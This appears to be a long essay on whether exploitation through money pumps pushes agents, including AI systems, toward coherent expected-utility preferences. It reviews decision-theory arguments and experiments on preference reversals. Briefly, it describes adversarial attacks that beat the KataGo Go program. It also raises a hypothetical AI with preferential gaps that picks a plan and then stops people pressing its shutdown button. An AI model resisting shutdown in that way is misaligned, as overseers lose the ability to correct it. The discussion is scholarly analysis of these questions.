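Ali and colleagues prove that, given enough rounds, the chair gets their favourite policy whenever every other policy has an alternative that both the chair and a majority prefer. Under majority rule, being able to pay people is enough to meet this condition. But the result depends on a deadline. In earlier models, a chair has much less power when the group can keep reconsidering forever. A board could therefore protect itself by changing its procedure, without making its majority preferences any less circular.

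So boards may avoid trouble partly because circular preferences are rare and partly because few chairs try to exploit them. This fits Bales's next point, that immunity to an exploit is useless if nobody attempts it. An exploiter must know the agent's preferences, want to exploit them and have the means. For example, someone with none of a rare mineral to trade can't exploit an AI's circular preferences about it.

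Bales adds that most exploitation does not depend on incoherence. Employers use their economic power, fraudsters lie, well-informed investors profit from ignorant ones, and states threaten their neighbours with armies. These methods work just as well on an agent that satisfies every axiom, so an exploiter who cannot run a money pump can try something else.

That gives less reason to tolerate incoherence. A money pump requires no force or lies, and the exploiter can repeat it, so it is still worth stopping, as Bales grants. But Loomes and colleagues think people avoid confidence tricks mostly by following simple rules, such as ignoring unsolicited offers at the door or by email, rather than by having consistent preferences. Such rules also give some protection against fraud, which consistency does not.

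### What coherence costs

Developers who put effort into making a system's preferences consistent have less left for other improvements. Bales suggests that a system might lose less money if its developers taught it about the stock market instead.

Full coherence also takes a great deal of computation. In *Tractable Choice*, Camara considers someone making many decisions at once, such as an investor choosing among thousands of shares. An investor who values the income from each share separately can consider the shares one at a time. But a risk-averse investor cares about total income, so the value of one share depends on all the others. Camara proves that maximising expected utility exactly is then intractable. On standard assumptions in computer science, any method that works in every case will sometimes need an amount of time that grows impractically fast as the number of shares rises.

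Camara also proves that, for many goals, an agent with limited time pursues its own goals better by being incoherent, which is more awkward for the idea that competence leads to coherence. The agent can guarantee itself at least half of the best achievable score, but only by making choices that no utility function fits. If it chooses as though it were maximising the expected value of some utility function, it can't guarantee any fixed share of that score.

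These theorems concern exact maximisation on every possible menu of options. An agent might still come very close on the menus it actually meets, and Bales accepts that advanced AI might approximate expected utility or use a coarser picture of the world. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), which endorses Bales's view of the computational demands, also allows that future systems may have enough computing power to solve the hard problems that matter. So computational limits rule out perfect coherence for most realistic agents, but the theorems do not show how much incoherence will remain or whether anyone could make money from it.

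The last drawback Bales describes applies to an AI that helps to design its successor. Omohundro's traveller keeps taking taxis round Berkeley, San Jose and San Francisco because its preferences go in a circle. Suppose the traveller could hand over to a successor that avoids the circle by preferring San Jose to San Francisco. The successor would pay for a taxi from San Francisco to San Jose. The traveller prefers San Francisco, so it would see the successor as paying to make things worse.

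The traveller might still accept this to avoid an endless taxi bill. That depends largely on how often the traveller faces the choice between San Francisco and San Jose compared with the whole circuit. The objection also fails when human developers redesign the agent, since they don't share the circular preference and consider only the bill.

### When somebody goes looking for weaknesses

Bales's case is strongest when exploits are only hypothetical. Bales recognises that an adversary could target any flaw in an agent's preferences, and might find more flaws if it had access to an AI's source code. The game of Go provides an unusually clear test of how well a highly capable system performs against an opponent that searches for its weaknesses.

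KataGo, an open-source program, plays Go far better than any human, but researchers trained an adversary that beat a 2022 version in 97% of games. The adversary steered KataGo into building a ring-shaped group of stones, which KataGo failed to recognise was in danger. KataGo's developer then added such positions to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) report in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that the retrained program never lost to the original adversary. But when they trained that adversary further, its win rate climbed back up to 92%, using 8% of the computing power used for the defence. Another adversary found a new trick, in which KataGo kept giving away two stones with no benefit.

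Tseng and colleagues also ran their own arms race, with nine rounds in which an adversary looked for attacks and KataGo learned to resist them. The final version of KataGo could beat the adversaries from all the earlier rounds. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing power spent on the defender, still won 81% of its games against it by using yet another ring. People can learn the defence against rings quite easily, but KataGo had apparently learned to handle only particular rings.

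This is a reason not to be reassured when nobody has attempted an exploit, because searching for exploits took much less effort than defending against them. But it also supports the view that pressure only patches errors locally, since repeated losses did not produce a general repair even within one family of mistakes.

Go is an imperfect stand-in for money pumps, which exploit circular preferences. KataGo's preferences aren't circular. It consistently plays to win but misjudges certain positions, which supports Bales's point that coherent goals offer little protection against exploitation. The adversaries could also query KataGo's network without limit during training. Traders can rarely practise on a victim this way, but people attacking a publicly available AI model often can.

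### One repair or many

An agent that cares only about avoiding losses might still find it cheapest to repair all its inconsistencies at once. Suppose it has 100 inconsistencies, five that would cost it £1,000 each and 95 that would cost it £1 each, and fixing any one of them costs £100. If it fixes them one at a time, it does best to fix the expensive five and leave the rest, for a total of £595, so a general repair makes sense only if it costs less than that. Now suppose an adversary can find all 100 and take £1,000 through each. Fixing them individually would cost £10,000, so a general repair would save money if it cost less than that.

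Such a repair is possible only if many inconsistencies have a common cause. Researchers can study this in some language models, which abandon a correct answer when the prompt contains a worthless hint. The hint might be a user's comment, such as "I think the answer is B", or an irrelevant fact about B. In consistency training, developers train a model to answer the same way with and without such hints.

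Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to resist one bias, favouring the answer a user suggests. The effect of that bias fell by 86% on new tasks. The effect of eight other biases that it was not trained to resist fell by 37% on average, compared with 12% for a version that had extra training on its own ordinary answers. However, training barely affected the model's tendency to favour an answer because of its position in a list, perhaps because the text contained no hint for it to learn to ignore.

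That is real transfer, and there is some evidence of why it happens. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) looked inside several models for the components that carry a hint's influence to the answer. In three of the models, they reset eight of these components to the state each would have had without the hint. This reversed 69% to 92% of the answers that the hint had switched, across four kinds of hint. Resetting eight randomly chosen components reversed at most 8%.

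However, a repair may not generalize well even when errors share a cause. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026), by the same three researchers, compared four methods of consistency training on two small models. All four made the models less likely to follow the kind of hint used in training, but the improvement was smaller for other kinds. The training hints all came before the question, and when the researchers moved a hint to the end of the prompt, two of the methods removed less than a tenth of its effect. The components that had accounted for the original errors still accounted for most of the remaining ones.

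The training also made the models worse at taking good advice, because correct hints lost about as much influence as wrong ones. Patching a single error would not normally have such a wide side effect, and a developer would have to count it as a drawback of the general repair.

Results also vary between models. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) reports that Chua and colleagues' method reduced untrained biases in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B but not, on average, in one of OpenAI's open models. A reinforcement learning method worked in both. Using a version of the same Llama model, Gupta and colleagues found that Chua's method barely helped with untrained hints, perhaps because they had always put the training hint in the same place. All these models are small or old, and larger ones may generalise better.

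On this evidence, a general repair can be worthwhile for a group of errors with a common source, if developers vary the training enough and accept the side effects. It is much less clear that one repair could fix every kind of axiom violation. For instance, correcting the habit that leads people to overprice $-bets would probably not change their choices in the Allais gambles.

### Narrow gains and relapse

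Bales concludes that pressure will push advanced AI toward behaving like an unexploitable agent, mostly in the situations it is likely to meet, and most strongly where exploitation is a serious risk. This is a weaker conclusion than the AI argument was meant to establish. An AI that deals mainly with people might then look coherent to them, as Yudkowsky also expects. But Yudkowsky expects coherence to spread because the system has learned a general way to avoid waste, while Bales expects it to develop where the risk of exploitation is serious, so a new kind of opponent may still find many ways to exploit the AI.

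On both the market discipline model and Bales's argument, exploitation should make preferences coherent only in narrow areas. A person who has lost money on a pair of bets should stop reversing their preference on that pair, and perhaps on others much like it. The loss should do little to correct inconsistencies with a different cause, such as those in the Allais gambles. An AI agent that overpaid one kind of seller should bargain better with such sellers but remain as careless as before in other dealings.

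This view also predicts that people will go back to their old answers when the pressure stops, but only if the better answers take more effort. That is plausible for pricing gambles, but in the auction Ben has no reason to raise the bid again once it has come down to £4. In AI systems, a repair may disappear unintentionally because developers keep retraining their models for other purposes. Gupta and colleagues cite earlier work in which harmless further training eroded a model's safety training. To test for relapse, an experimenter would have to stop taking people's money, wait, and offer them the same bets again when a reversal could no longer lose them money.

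## The view that agents can escape exploitation without expected-utility preferences

The two views described so far differ on how many of its preferences an agent must change to stop losing money. Other writers think it may not need to change any. It could instead change how it acts on them, for instance by remembering what it has already turned down. If that works, even unlimited pressure would not select for expected-utility coherence, because other kinds of agent would be just as safe from exploitation.

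### What the theorems leave open

AI safety writers often cite theorems for the claim that an agent must either maximise expected utility or risk throwing away something it values. Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, examined the theorems usually cited and found that none shows this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem identifies which preferences fit the expected-utility formula, but it doesn't concern losses. "Dutch book" arguments do concern sure losses, but they restrict only an agent's beliefs. Wald's complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky counts among the serious results, comes closest, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, so it gives no reason to expect an agent to develop such preferences.

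Rohin Shah disagreed in the comments and supplied a small theorem about agents that can say how much they would pay to move from any state of the world to any other. If nobody can lead such an agent through a series of moves back to its starting state at a net loss, its preferences are not circular. Thornley accepted this but pointed out that it only rules out circular preferences. Shah had already noted that an agent able to price every possible move must have complete preferences. Shah still thought it unfair to attack a plain-English summary for omitting some of a theorem's assumptions, but by the end the two agreed about what the theorems prove.

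People still make the argument from the money pump for intransitive preferences alone. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, uses it to argue that competition may select for agents that look like maximisers. At best, this money pump supports transitivity, which is only one of the four axioms.

### Preferences with gaps

*An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026) quotes the game theorist Robert Aumann, who called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms. Being unable to rank two options is different from being indifferent between them, and Thornley explains how to tell which is the case.

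Someone torn between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may be just as torn after we add a dollar to the egg. Thornley calls this kind of lack of preference a preferential gap. It differs from indifference, because someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will take whichever one gets an extra dollar.

A gap in someone's preferences can cost them money. Suppose someone owns an egg and would rather have the egg than the egg and a dollar less, but can't rank an album against either. A trader offers the album for the egg, and the owner has no objection and accepts. The trader then offers to return the egg in exchange for the album and a dollar. The owner has no objection to that either, and ends up with the same egg and a dollar less.

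This pump is less reliable than the one the corrupt dean used on the professor, because the professor wanted each swap. The owner of the egg could refuse either trade without going against any preference, so the trader might only swap an album for an egg. But an owner who picks arbitrarily each time will sometimes lose.

Thornley proposes that agents never choose an option they like less than one they have already turned down. After the first trade, the owner has turned down the egg, so they may not accept the egg with a dollar less, and they keep the album. Keeping it doesn't go against their preferences, because they never preferred the egg with a dollar less to the album.

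Thornley proves that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which trades are coming, and it can work out what it would do later. Suppose the rule forbade one option because the agent had turned down something better, and the only alternative was worse still. Both options would then be worse than what the agent had turned down, and an agent that looked ahead would not have got into that position. An agent that did not foresee the offers might, and the rule would then forbid every available option.

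A simpler policy is to swap only for things you definitely prefer. That would also have saved the dollar, but it misses opportunities. If the trader had planned to return the egg along with a dollar, an owner who refused the first swap would never have received that dollar.

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, therefore sets a higher standard, on which an agent must neither accept a sure loss nor pass up a sure gain. Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies to whole plans. The agent discards any plan it likes less than another available one, and from the rest it picks one that was not already inferior at an earlier stage. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule meets the standard, even when chance affects the results. The agent's preferences need not be complete, or even fully transitive, as long as they contain no loop in which at least one step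 is a strict preference.

### Looking ahead

Agents with circular preferences are harder to protect from exploitation, because they want each of the trades that ruin them. But the professor, who prefers full to associate, associate to assistant and assistant to full, can reason backwards if they know the dean's offers in advance. Once they had the associate post, they would pay to return to the full professorship. Giving up the assistant post would therefore leave them a full professor again, $60 poorer than when they started, and they would rather stay an assistant. So they pay to move from full to assistant professor and refuse the next swap, from assistant to associate.

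Gustafsson's answer is a money pump in which the payment comes first. In the example of the dean and the professor, the dean would announce three offers, and the professor could accept only one.

1. Pay $20 and keep the full professorship.
2. Swap the full professorship for the associate post, free of charge.
3. Swap the full professorship for the assistant post, free of charge.

The professor would accept the third offer, since they prefer the assistant post to the full professorship. Refusing the second offer would therefore make them an assistant, and they would rather be an associate, so they would accept it. This means that refusing the first offer would make them an associate, and they would rather be a full professor with $20 less. They therefore accept the first offer and pay the dean $20 for a job they could have kept by refusing all three offers.

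Gustafsson extends this scheme until the victim pays over $1,000,000, as long as the preferences stay circular as the sums change. In *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) also argue that looking ahead does not protect agents with circular preferences from exploitation.

Gustafsson's pump for independence works in much the same way, and Yudkowsky's switch can illustrate it. This time the switch starts at B, the gamble on $5 million, which the gambler prefers until the coin toss. If they win the toss, they will prefer the certain $1 million and can move the switch to A for free. Before the toss, a trader offers to glue the switch in place for a penny. The gambler foresees that without the glue they will move it to A if they win, so they pay. They could have had the same gamble for free by leaving the switch at B.

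### Keeping to a plan

Both victims pay because they can't trust themselves to stick to a plan. In a 1990 book on choices that unfold over time, the philosopher Edward McClennen described resolute agents, who pick the plan that looks best at the outset and carry it out even if they would later prefer to do something else. A resolute professor decides to refuse all three offers, does so, and keeps both the job and the $20. A resolute gambler wins the toss and leaves the switch at B. Neither has become coherent, because the professor's preferences still go in a circle and the gambler's still violate independence.

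Cubitt and Sugden (2001) give a more general result in *On money pumps*. They define invulnerability to money pumps precisely and show that behaviour can meet the definition while satisfying none of the standard consistency assumptions. This remains true if the agent must also be "maximally opportunist", which broadly means that it doesn't pass up gains. They get behaviour that fits a consistent ranking and obeys the sure-thing principle, a close relative of independence, only after adding two more conditions.

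Gustafsson distinguishes six ways of being resolute and rejects them all. The professor might still want the assistant post when the dean finally offers it, but refuse anyway. Gustafsson thinks that is irrational, because the professor is acting against everything they care about at that moment. If making the plan instead changed what the professor wants, they escaped exploitation by giving up their circular preferences, which suggests that something was wrong with those preferences. Or the plan might make the professor unable to accept. Gustafsson doubts that plans can do this, and adds that being able to make yourself unable to accept is an extra option, for which the dean could charge.

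In two other versions, the professor has a desire to stick to plans, either as a second-order preference or as an ordinary one. Gustafsson replies that a second-order desire should be counted among the professor's ordinary preferences, and that such a preference would be strange because the earlier decision is a sunk cost by the time of the last offer.

The mildest version is to keep to your plan unless you would prefer to drop it. This wouldn't protect the professor, who would prefer to drop the plan, but it would protect the owner of the egg. Gustafsson agrees that it would block the money pump for completeness, but he sees nothing irrational in dropping a plan when you have no preference either way.

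### A pump for cautious people

Without plans or memory, the owner of the egg might protect themselves by being cautious. Gustafsson argues that the owner's mistake was to give up the egg at all, since the swap could lead to something worse than the egg but not to anything better. A cautious owner refuses such a swap, which defeats the simple pump. But Gustafsson then builds another pump that exploits this caution. The trader announces four offers, and the owner may again accept only one.

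1. Keep the egg and pay $1.
2. Keep the egg and pay $2.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

At the fourth offer the owner might accept or refuse, so they could end up with the album and a dollar less. They would therefore take the album at the third offer to avoid that risk. The second offer is then a choice between the egg with $2 less and the album, and they might choose either. At the first offer, paying $1 avoids the risk of paying $2, and the album is no better than the egg with $1 less, so they pay $1 for an egg they already had.

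Thornley's rule defeats this pump too. An owner who has refused to pay $1 for the egg will not pay $2 for it, and one who has refused the free album will not pay $1 for it. They can therefore refuse the first offer knowing that nothing bad will follow. Gustafsson's argument relies on the principle that only the options still available should affect a choice. Thornley's rule violates that principle because it takes past options into account.

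Whether that is rational may matter less here than in philosophy. Gustafsson says the argument is meant to show that circular preferences are irrational, however unlikely anyone is to meet the dean, and not that they are likely to have bad effects. But exploitation puts pressure on preferences only through losses. A professor who refuses three offers still has the $20, so no competitor gains an advantage by being more rational. Software may also be easier to make resolute than people are, because a developer can make it unable to depart from a plan.

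One of Gustafsson's replies does apply here. If an agent escapes exploitation by changing what it wants, then the pressure has changed its preferences, though perhaps only for that series of offers, which would be local patching.

### Continuity

Gustafsson gives the example of someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but will not accept any risk of death, however small, to get the second bar. This violates continuity, which requires that some risk be small enough to accept.

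Suppose this person has two candy bars and a one in a million chance of sudden death. They will pay a penny to remove the risk, and would pay the same penny if the risk were one in a billion or one in a trillion. The trader can therefore collect a fixed sum for a service that is as close to worthless as the trader likes.

But what the buyer gets never becomes completely worthless, because it makes them a little less likely to die, which is what they wanted. Gustafsson therefore describes this as almost a money pump, and admits that the principle behind it may be less plausible than the rule against paying for what you could have for free. The case is stronger against someone who thinks that one outcome is infinitely better than another, since they should be willing to pay any finite sum for the tiniest extra chance of the better outcome. Gustafsson calls that fanatical, and it could be expensive,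 but it isn't a sure loss.

### Would an agent fill in its own gaps?

*Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell 2023) argues that an agent with incomplete preferences has a reason to complete them even if nobody exploits it. Wentworth had earlier argued the opposite, that a market or a committee could be unexploitable without maximising any utility function.

Their example is a pizza the two of them have to share. Both like sausage best and plain cheese least. In between, Wentworth prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy, while Lorell prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. People offer them other pizzas at random, and either of them can veto a swap. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but can't rank anchovy against either. So they will refuse to swap mushroom for anchovy or anchovy for pepperoni, although the two swaps together would please them both.

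So they sign a contract under which Wentworth will stop vetoing the swap from mushroom to anchovy, and Lorell will stop vetoing the swap from anchovy to pepperoni. The pair now has a complete ranking, with sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

This could be a bad deal for one of them if one kind of swap comes up much more often than the other, but they can correct for that with a lottery. Suppose that, in every hundred evenings, Wentworth's promise would change ten from mushroom to anchovy, and Lorell's would change twenty from anchovy to pepperoni. If they toss a coin when they sign, and Lorell's promise binds only on heads, they can expect ten fewer mushroom evenings, ten more pepperoni evenings and as many anchovy evenings as before, so both are better off.

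Wentworth and Lorell claim that a similar contract is available whenever an agent, like the owner of the egg, prefers one option to another and can't rank a third against either. They conclude that such preferences are unstable, and that an agent that can rewrite itself will keep making these deals until it maximises a utility function.

They also list weaknesses in the argument. The pair are short-sighted when they trade, since they never accept a worse pizza in the hope of swapping it for a better one, but far-sighted when they sign the contract. That combination makes most sense if somebody else, such as a designer, sets the preferences in advance. Negotiations can also break down. If the two disagree about which offers are likely, there may be no lottery they both like, though they could perhaps bet on their disagreement instead. A pizza's trading value may also change as time runs out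 or as they learn more, so the contract would have to allow for that.

Petersen denies that incomplete preferences lead to this kind of waste, since the veto is only one way of acting on them. An agent that compares whole plans would also reject the vetoes if it could see a plan that was better by both partners' standards. So the two sides agree that a capable agent would stop refusing those swaps, but disagree about whether it ends up with complete preferences.

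Petersen says it does not, and compares it to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. The mule picks one arbitrarily. Once it starts walking toward the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it still doesn't prefer hay. If the agent discovers new options, it may have to favour one of two options that it can't rank, but Petersen proves a limit on this. Suppose its options fall into groups, and it can compare any two options in the same group but none in different groups. Then its choice will always remain arbitrary among at least as many options as there are groups.

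Wentworth replied that once the agent has picked a plan at the start, it still acts as though its preferences were complete. This matters because Thornley has proposed using preferential gaps to build an AI that lets people shut it down, since it would have no preference about whether they press the shutdown button. Wentworth fears that such an AI might arbitrarily pick a plan in which nobody presses the button, and then stop anyone from pressing it.

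Petersen's distinction is worth keeping for the question of coherence because an experimenter could observe the difference, though not from a single choice. A mule that prefers hay will go to the hay every time, while a mule with a gap between hay and water may go to the hay one day and the water another, even if someone has added a little more hay.

The contract argument also seems to suit some agents better than others. A committee's members can bargain with each other, but the owner of the egg may simply have no view about how it compares with the album, in which case there are no separate parties within the owner to make a contract.

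Developers may not want to fill the gaps in an AI's preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that a safe AI must violate both completeness and continuity. It also points out that developers usually train AI systems on human judgements of which of two answers is better, without letting people say that the two can't be compared. An AI that ranks everything may therefore have learned to do so from this data, without ever having lost anything because of a gap.

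*Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026) similarly predicts that what people choose to train and deploy will matter more than money pumps. One of its examples is a chess program that considers only legal moves, so it can be extremely hard to beat without having preferences about the rest of the world.

### Which axioms exploitation could enforce

How much a trader can enforce depends on how the agent chooses. The last two columns are for an agent that knows which offers are coming.

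| What the agent violates | Judges each offer separately | Looks ahead, but does not keep to plans | Looks ahead and keeps to plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity, through circular preferences | Sure loss | Sure loss | No loss |
| Independence, as in the switch example | Sure loss | Sure loss | No loss |
| Completeness | Possible loss | Sure loss if it is cautious in Gustafsson's sense | No loss |
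| Continuity | No sure loss | No sure loss | No sure loss |

Exploitation arguments are therefore strongest against circular preferences and violations of independence like the gambler's, because Gustafsson's money pumps for these do not assume that the agent's preferences are complete. Gustafsson's arguments for the full versions of transitivity and independence do assume completeness, so, as Thornley points out, they fail if the case for completeness fails.

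The last column also doesn't show how hard each kind of protection is to maintain. An agent with gaps in its preferences only needs to remember what it has turned down, and if it looks ahead, it never has to refuse anything it wants. An agent with circular preferences has to turn down an offer it wants at that moment, so its protection seems more likely to fail, especially if the agent is a person.

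Real traders don't announce all their offers in advance, which helps the case for coherence. Someone with a consistent ranking of jobs can judge each of the dean's swaps without remembering past offers or predicting future ones, and will never pay to end up back where they started. A resolute professor needs a plan that covers offers nobody has mentioned yet. But even perfectly coherent agents sometimes need foresight, because they can lose by taking every improvement they are offered. Gustafsson describes an endless series of offers, each adding a little more money, in which anyone who accepts them all must give everything back and pay a penalty.

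Pressure could therefore favour coherence because it is a simple defence against surprises, but it could also favour a good memory or a firm policy of refusing certain trades. An experimenter could test which has happened in a software agent by erasing its record of earlier offers halfway through a series of trades. If the agent has repaired its preferences, it will still refuse to pay to end up with what it started with. If it was relying on its memory, it may start losing money again. An experimenter can't erase a person's memory this way, but could disguise the later offers so that they no longer seem connected to the earlier ones.

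## Whether people who are money-pumped learn to be consistent elsewhere

Since the 1980s, experimenters have run money pumps on people who reverse their preferences, and have kept the money those people lost. Some experimenters then offered the same people new bets, or asked them about imaginary ones, to find out whether they had learned to choose consistently there too.

### The same bets twice

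In 1985 Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and John O'Brien repeated Grether and Plott's experiment with a money pump added. As Braga describes it, each participant chose one bet from each of six pairs and priced all twelve bets. The experimenters warned them that they might have to make any trade that fitted their answers, but did not mention a money pump.

Afterwards the experimenters ran one round of the money pump on every pair where the person had reversed their preference. The losses came out of a $7 stake. Everyone then repeated the same choice and pricing tasks. Another group also did the tasks twice, but without being pumped.

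This was a little unfair, because participants had to buy a bet at the lowest price they had said they would sell it for, and many people would pay less for a bet than they would sell it for. Berg and colleagues therefore asked some participants for prices in a different way, without the conflicting instructions, and got much the same results. The figures below combine both sets of results.

| Berg and colleagues' experiment | First run | Second run |
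|---|---|---|
| Reversals per person, with the pump | 2.42 | 1.60 |
| Reversals per person, without the pump | 1.89 | 1.68 |
| Average size of a reversal, with the pump | $3.27 | $1.77 |
| Average size of a reversal, without the pump | $4.79 | $3.41 |

The size of a reversal is the gap between the two prices, which is also what a person loses each time round the pump.

Braga concludes that people become less inconsistent after being money-pumped. Preference reversals fell by about a third in the pumped group and by only about a ninth in the unpumped group. But the pumped group began with more reversals, and in the second run the two groups reversed almost equally often. If the pumped group's initial count was high partly by chance, it would have fallen somewhat anyway. The average size of a reversal also shrank by similar amounts, $1.50 with the pump and $1.38 without it, so much of that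 change probably came from practice.

The pump looks more effective if we multiply the number of reversals by their size, which gives roughly what a trader could take from each person in one pass. This amount fell from about $8 to about $3 for the pumped group, and from about $9 to about $6 for the others. So losing money probably did help. But the pumped group still reversed on more than a quarter of the six pairs, after losing money on an average of more than two of them.

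In the first run, before anyone had lost anything, the pumped group reversed more often than the other group, but by smaller amounts. Braga suggests that some of them priced the $-bet very low because they were afraid of having to buy it at their own price. That would produce non-standard reversals, which are usually small because people don't put high prices on P-bets. The published figures don't show whether this happened, because they separate the two kinds of reversal only for one of the groups without the pump. In that group, standard reversals became slightly more common with practice, rising from 51% to 58% of P-bet choices.

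Since both runs used the same bets, this experiment could not reveal transfer.

### New bets

In *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, Chu and Chu (1990) showed people three pairs of bets, one pair at a time. For each pair, participants said which bet they preferred and named a "fair" price for each bet. If their answers agreed, they went on to the next pair. If not, the experimenter immediately ran the money pump on them for real money and asked about the same pair again, repeating this until their answers agreed.

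Of the 83 participants, 29 reversed on the first pair, and they stopped after an average of 1.7 rounds of arbitrage. Only 5 of the 29 reversed on the second pair, and none did on the third, so Chu and Chu concluded that the learning lasts.

Of the 54 people who were consistent on the first pair, and so had not lost any money, 11 reversed on the second and were money-pumped there. On the third pair, 1 of those 11 reversed, as did 6 of the 43 who had been consistent on both earlier pairs.

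| Experience before seeing the pair | Reversed on the second pair | Reversed on the third pair |
|---|---|---|
| Pumped at least once | 5 of 29 (17%) | 1 of 40 (3%) |
| Never pumped | 11 of 54 (20%) | 6 of 43 (14%) |

On the second pair, people who had just lost money reversed almost as often as people who had lost nothing. This comparison is biased against the pump, because Chu and Chu pumped only people who reversed on the first pair, and people who reverse once tend to do it again, as in Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment. Without the pump, many more than 5 of the 29 people who were pumped would probably have reversed on the second pair. The pump may have made an unusually inconsistent group about as consistent as everyone else. To measure how much it helped, the experiment would have needed some people who reversed on the first pair but were not pumped.

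The third pair gives better evidence, because the pumped group did better in spite of this bias. But the numbers are small. If the pump had no effect and both groups were equally prone to reverse, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in nine. The people who had never been pumped also did better on the third pair than on the second. Practice might explain that, or the third pair may have tempted fewer people to reverse, or those most likely to reverse may already have done so and moved to the other row of the table.

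A more serious problem is that nobody in this experiment ever played the bets. Participants could lose money only if their answers were inconsistent, so they had no reason to think about which bet they would enjoy more or what either was worth to them. Someone who said without thinking that they preferred the P-bet, and that it was worth $90 and the $-bet $80, was as safe from losing money as someone who had thought hard about both. An easy way to avoid losses was to give the higher price to whichever bet they had just chosen. This works on any pair of bets, so using it on new ones would look like transfer.

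One of Lichtenstein and Slovic's interviews illustrates how this can happen. A student had chosen the P-bet over the $-bet three times, but his latest prices were 400 points for the P-bet and 550 for the $-bet. Sarah Lichtenstein talked him through one round of a money pump, which left him 149 points down. He saw the problem before she finished ("I'm losing money") and first thought of changing the 550. To avoid being pumped again, he would have had to cut it to 399 or less. He said that would be "just to make myself look rational", because he wouldn't really sell the bet for 399 points. He didn't want to change his choice either, because he still preferred to play the P-bet.

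In Chu and Chu's experiment, this student would have kept losing money to the pump until he changed one of these answers. He would then have counted as having learned to be consistent.

### Grizzly bears and imaginary losses

Governments often want to know what people would pay to protect wildlife or clean air, which nobody buys and sells. Economists estimate this with surveys, where no trader can exploit inconsistent answers. Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003), in *Rationality spillovers*, therefore tested whether the discipline of a market-like setting would also make people's choices more consistent in a setting without a market.

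In one experiment, people who had learned from a money pump to stop reversing their preferences also reversed less on new, purely hypothetical bets, where inconsistency could no longer cost them anything. This happened even when the prizes were experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. According to Loomes and colleagues, who summarise the experiment, people became more consistent mainly by putting lower prices on the $-bet.

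This is better evidence of transfer than anything in Chu and Chu's experiment, because people were not just protecting their money. It also fits poorly with the market discipline hypothesis, which predicts no particular change in errors that lose people no money, such as those about imaginary bears.

In *Rationality Crossovers* (2007), Cherry and Shogren also taught some people about money pumps using made-up examples, without taking any money from them, and these people became more consistent too. Both real and made-up money pumps also tended to lower the prices people put on other lotteries with a low probability of winning. These lotteries were not part of a preference reversal task, so people made no choices that their prices could conflict with.

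If a made-up example is enough to make people consistent, the loss may matter mostly because it gets their attention and shows them their mistake. That weakens the case that exploitation makes people consistent, since a good explanation might have the same effect. Participants may also have been trying to please the experimenter, because anyone who has just heard an experimenter explain how inconsistent people lose money can guess which answers the experimenter considers sensible. Some of the men Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed changed their answers before they had heard about the money pump.

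### What people learned

Jason Shogren, who worked on both of these studies, takes a broad view of such results. Ehmke and Shogren (2008), in *Experimental methods for environment and development economics*, write that people grow more rational when the institutions they deal with, or the other people around them, reward good choices and penalise bad ones. They add that repeated exposure to a market lets people gain experience of their own minds as well as of the market, which is close to Plott's idea that people discover their preferences through practice. (They also warn against stretching a finding beyond the context that produced it.)

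A simpler explanation is that people learned to put lower prices on long shots. This rule would stop most reversals, since most involve a high price for the $-bet. It would work equally well on imaginary bets and on bets about bears, because these pairs also contain a long shot. It would also lower the prices people put on other low-probability lotteries, which is what Cherry and Shogren found.

General learning could produce the same results, because people who overprice long shots will lower those prices as they become more consistent. But a lower price is an improvement only if the old one was too high compared with what the person would choose, and only if they stop before the price is too low. Loomes and Pogrebna found that people overprice both long shots and P-bets when they state selling prices. If so, someone who has learned only to lower their prices for long shots will still turn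 down good offers for a P-bet.

An experimenter could test the two explanations by money-pumping people over the prices they put on bets, then giving them a task that Robin Cubitt, Alistair Munro and Chris Starmer used for another purpose. In the version that Braga describes, people said what chance of winning £10 would be just as good as each bet, instead of putting a price on it. They made standard and non-standard reversals about equally often. Someone who had only learned from the pumping to mark down long shots would make fewer standard reversals but more non-standard ones, whereas someone who had become generally more consistent should make fewer of both.

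Whichever explanation is right, people changed more than the answers that had cost them money. Local patching, in the sense of correcting one pair of bets at a time, doesn't describe what they did well. But the new tasks all closely resembled the old ones, and the same pricing habit could have caused the errors in each of them. Bales and others who expect only narrow repairs can accept this much transfer. Evidence that pressure makes agents coherent in general would have to show some improvement in an inconsistency with a different cause.

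It is also unclear how often people meet this kind of pressure outside a laboratory. Loomes and colleagues find it easy to see why people are sobered by an unmistakable loss that comes a few minutes after the answer that caused it. But professional arbitrage affects ordinary consumers only indirectly, through prices. Braga adds that arbitrage mainly disciplines people who care about resale prices, such as currency traders. People who buy something because they like it are unlikely to have their inconsistencies exposed so plainly.

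Loomes and colleagues think the findings may be more useful for designing surveys than for explaining everyday behaviour. In *Preference reversals*, for example, Christopher McIntosh (2014) proposes building arbitrage into a survey method that economists already use to value public goods.

### Learning without a loss

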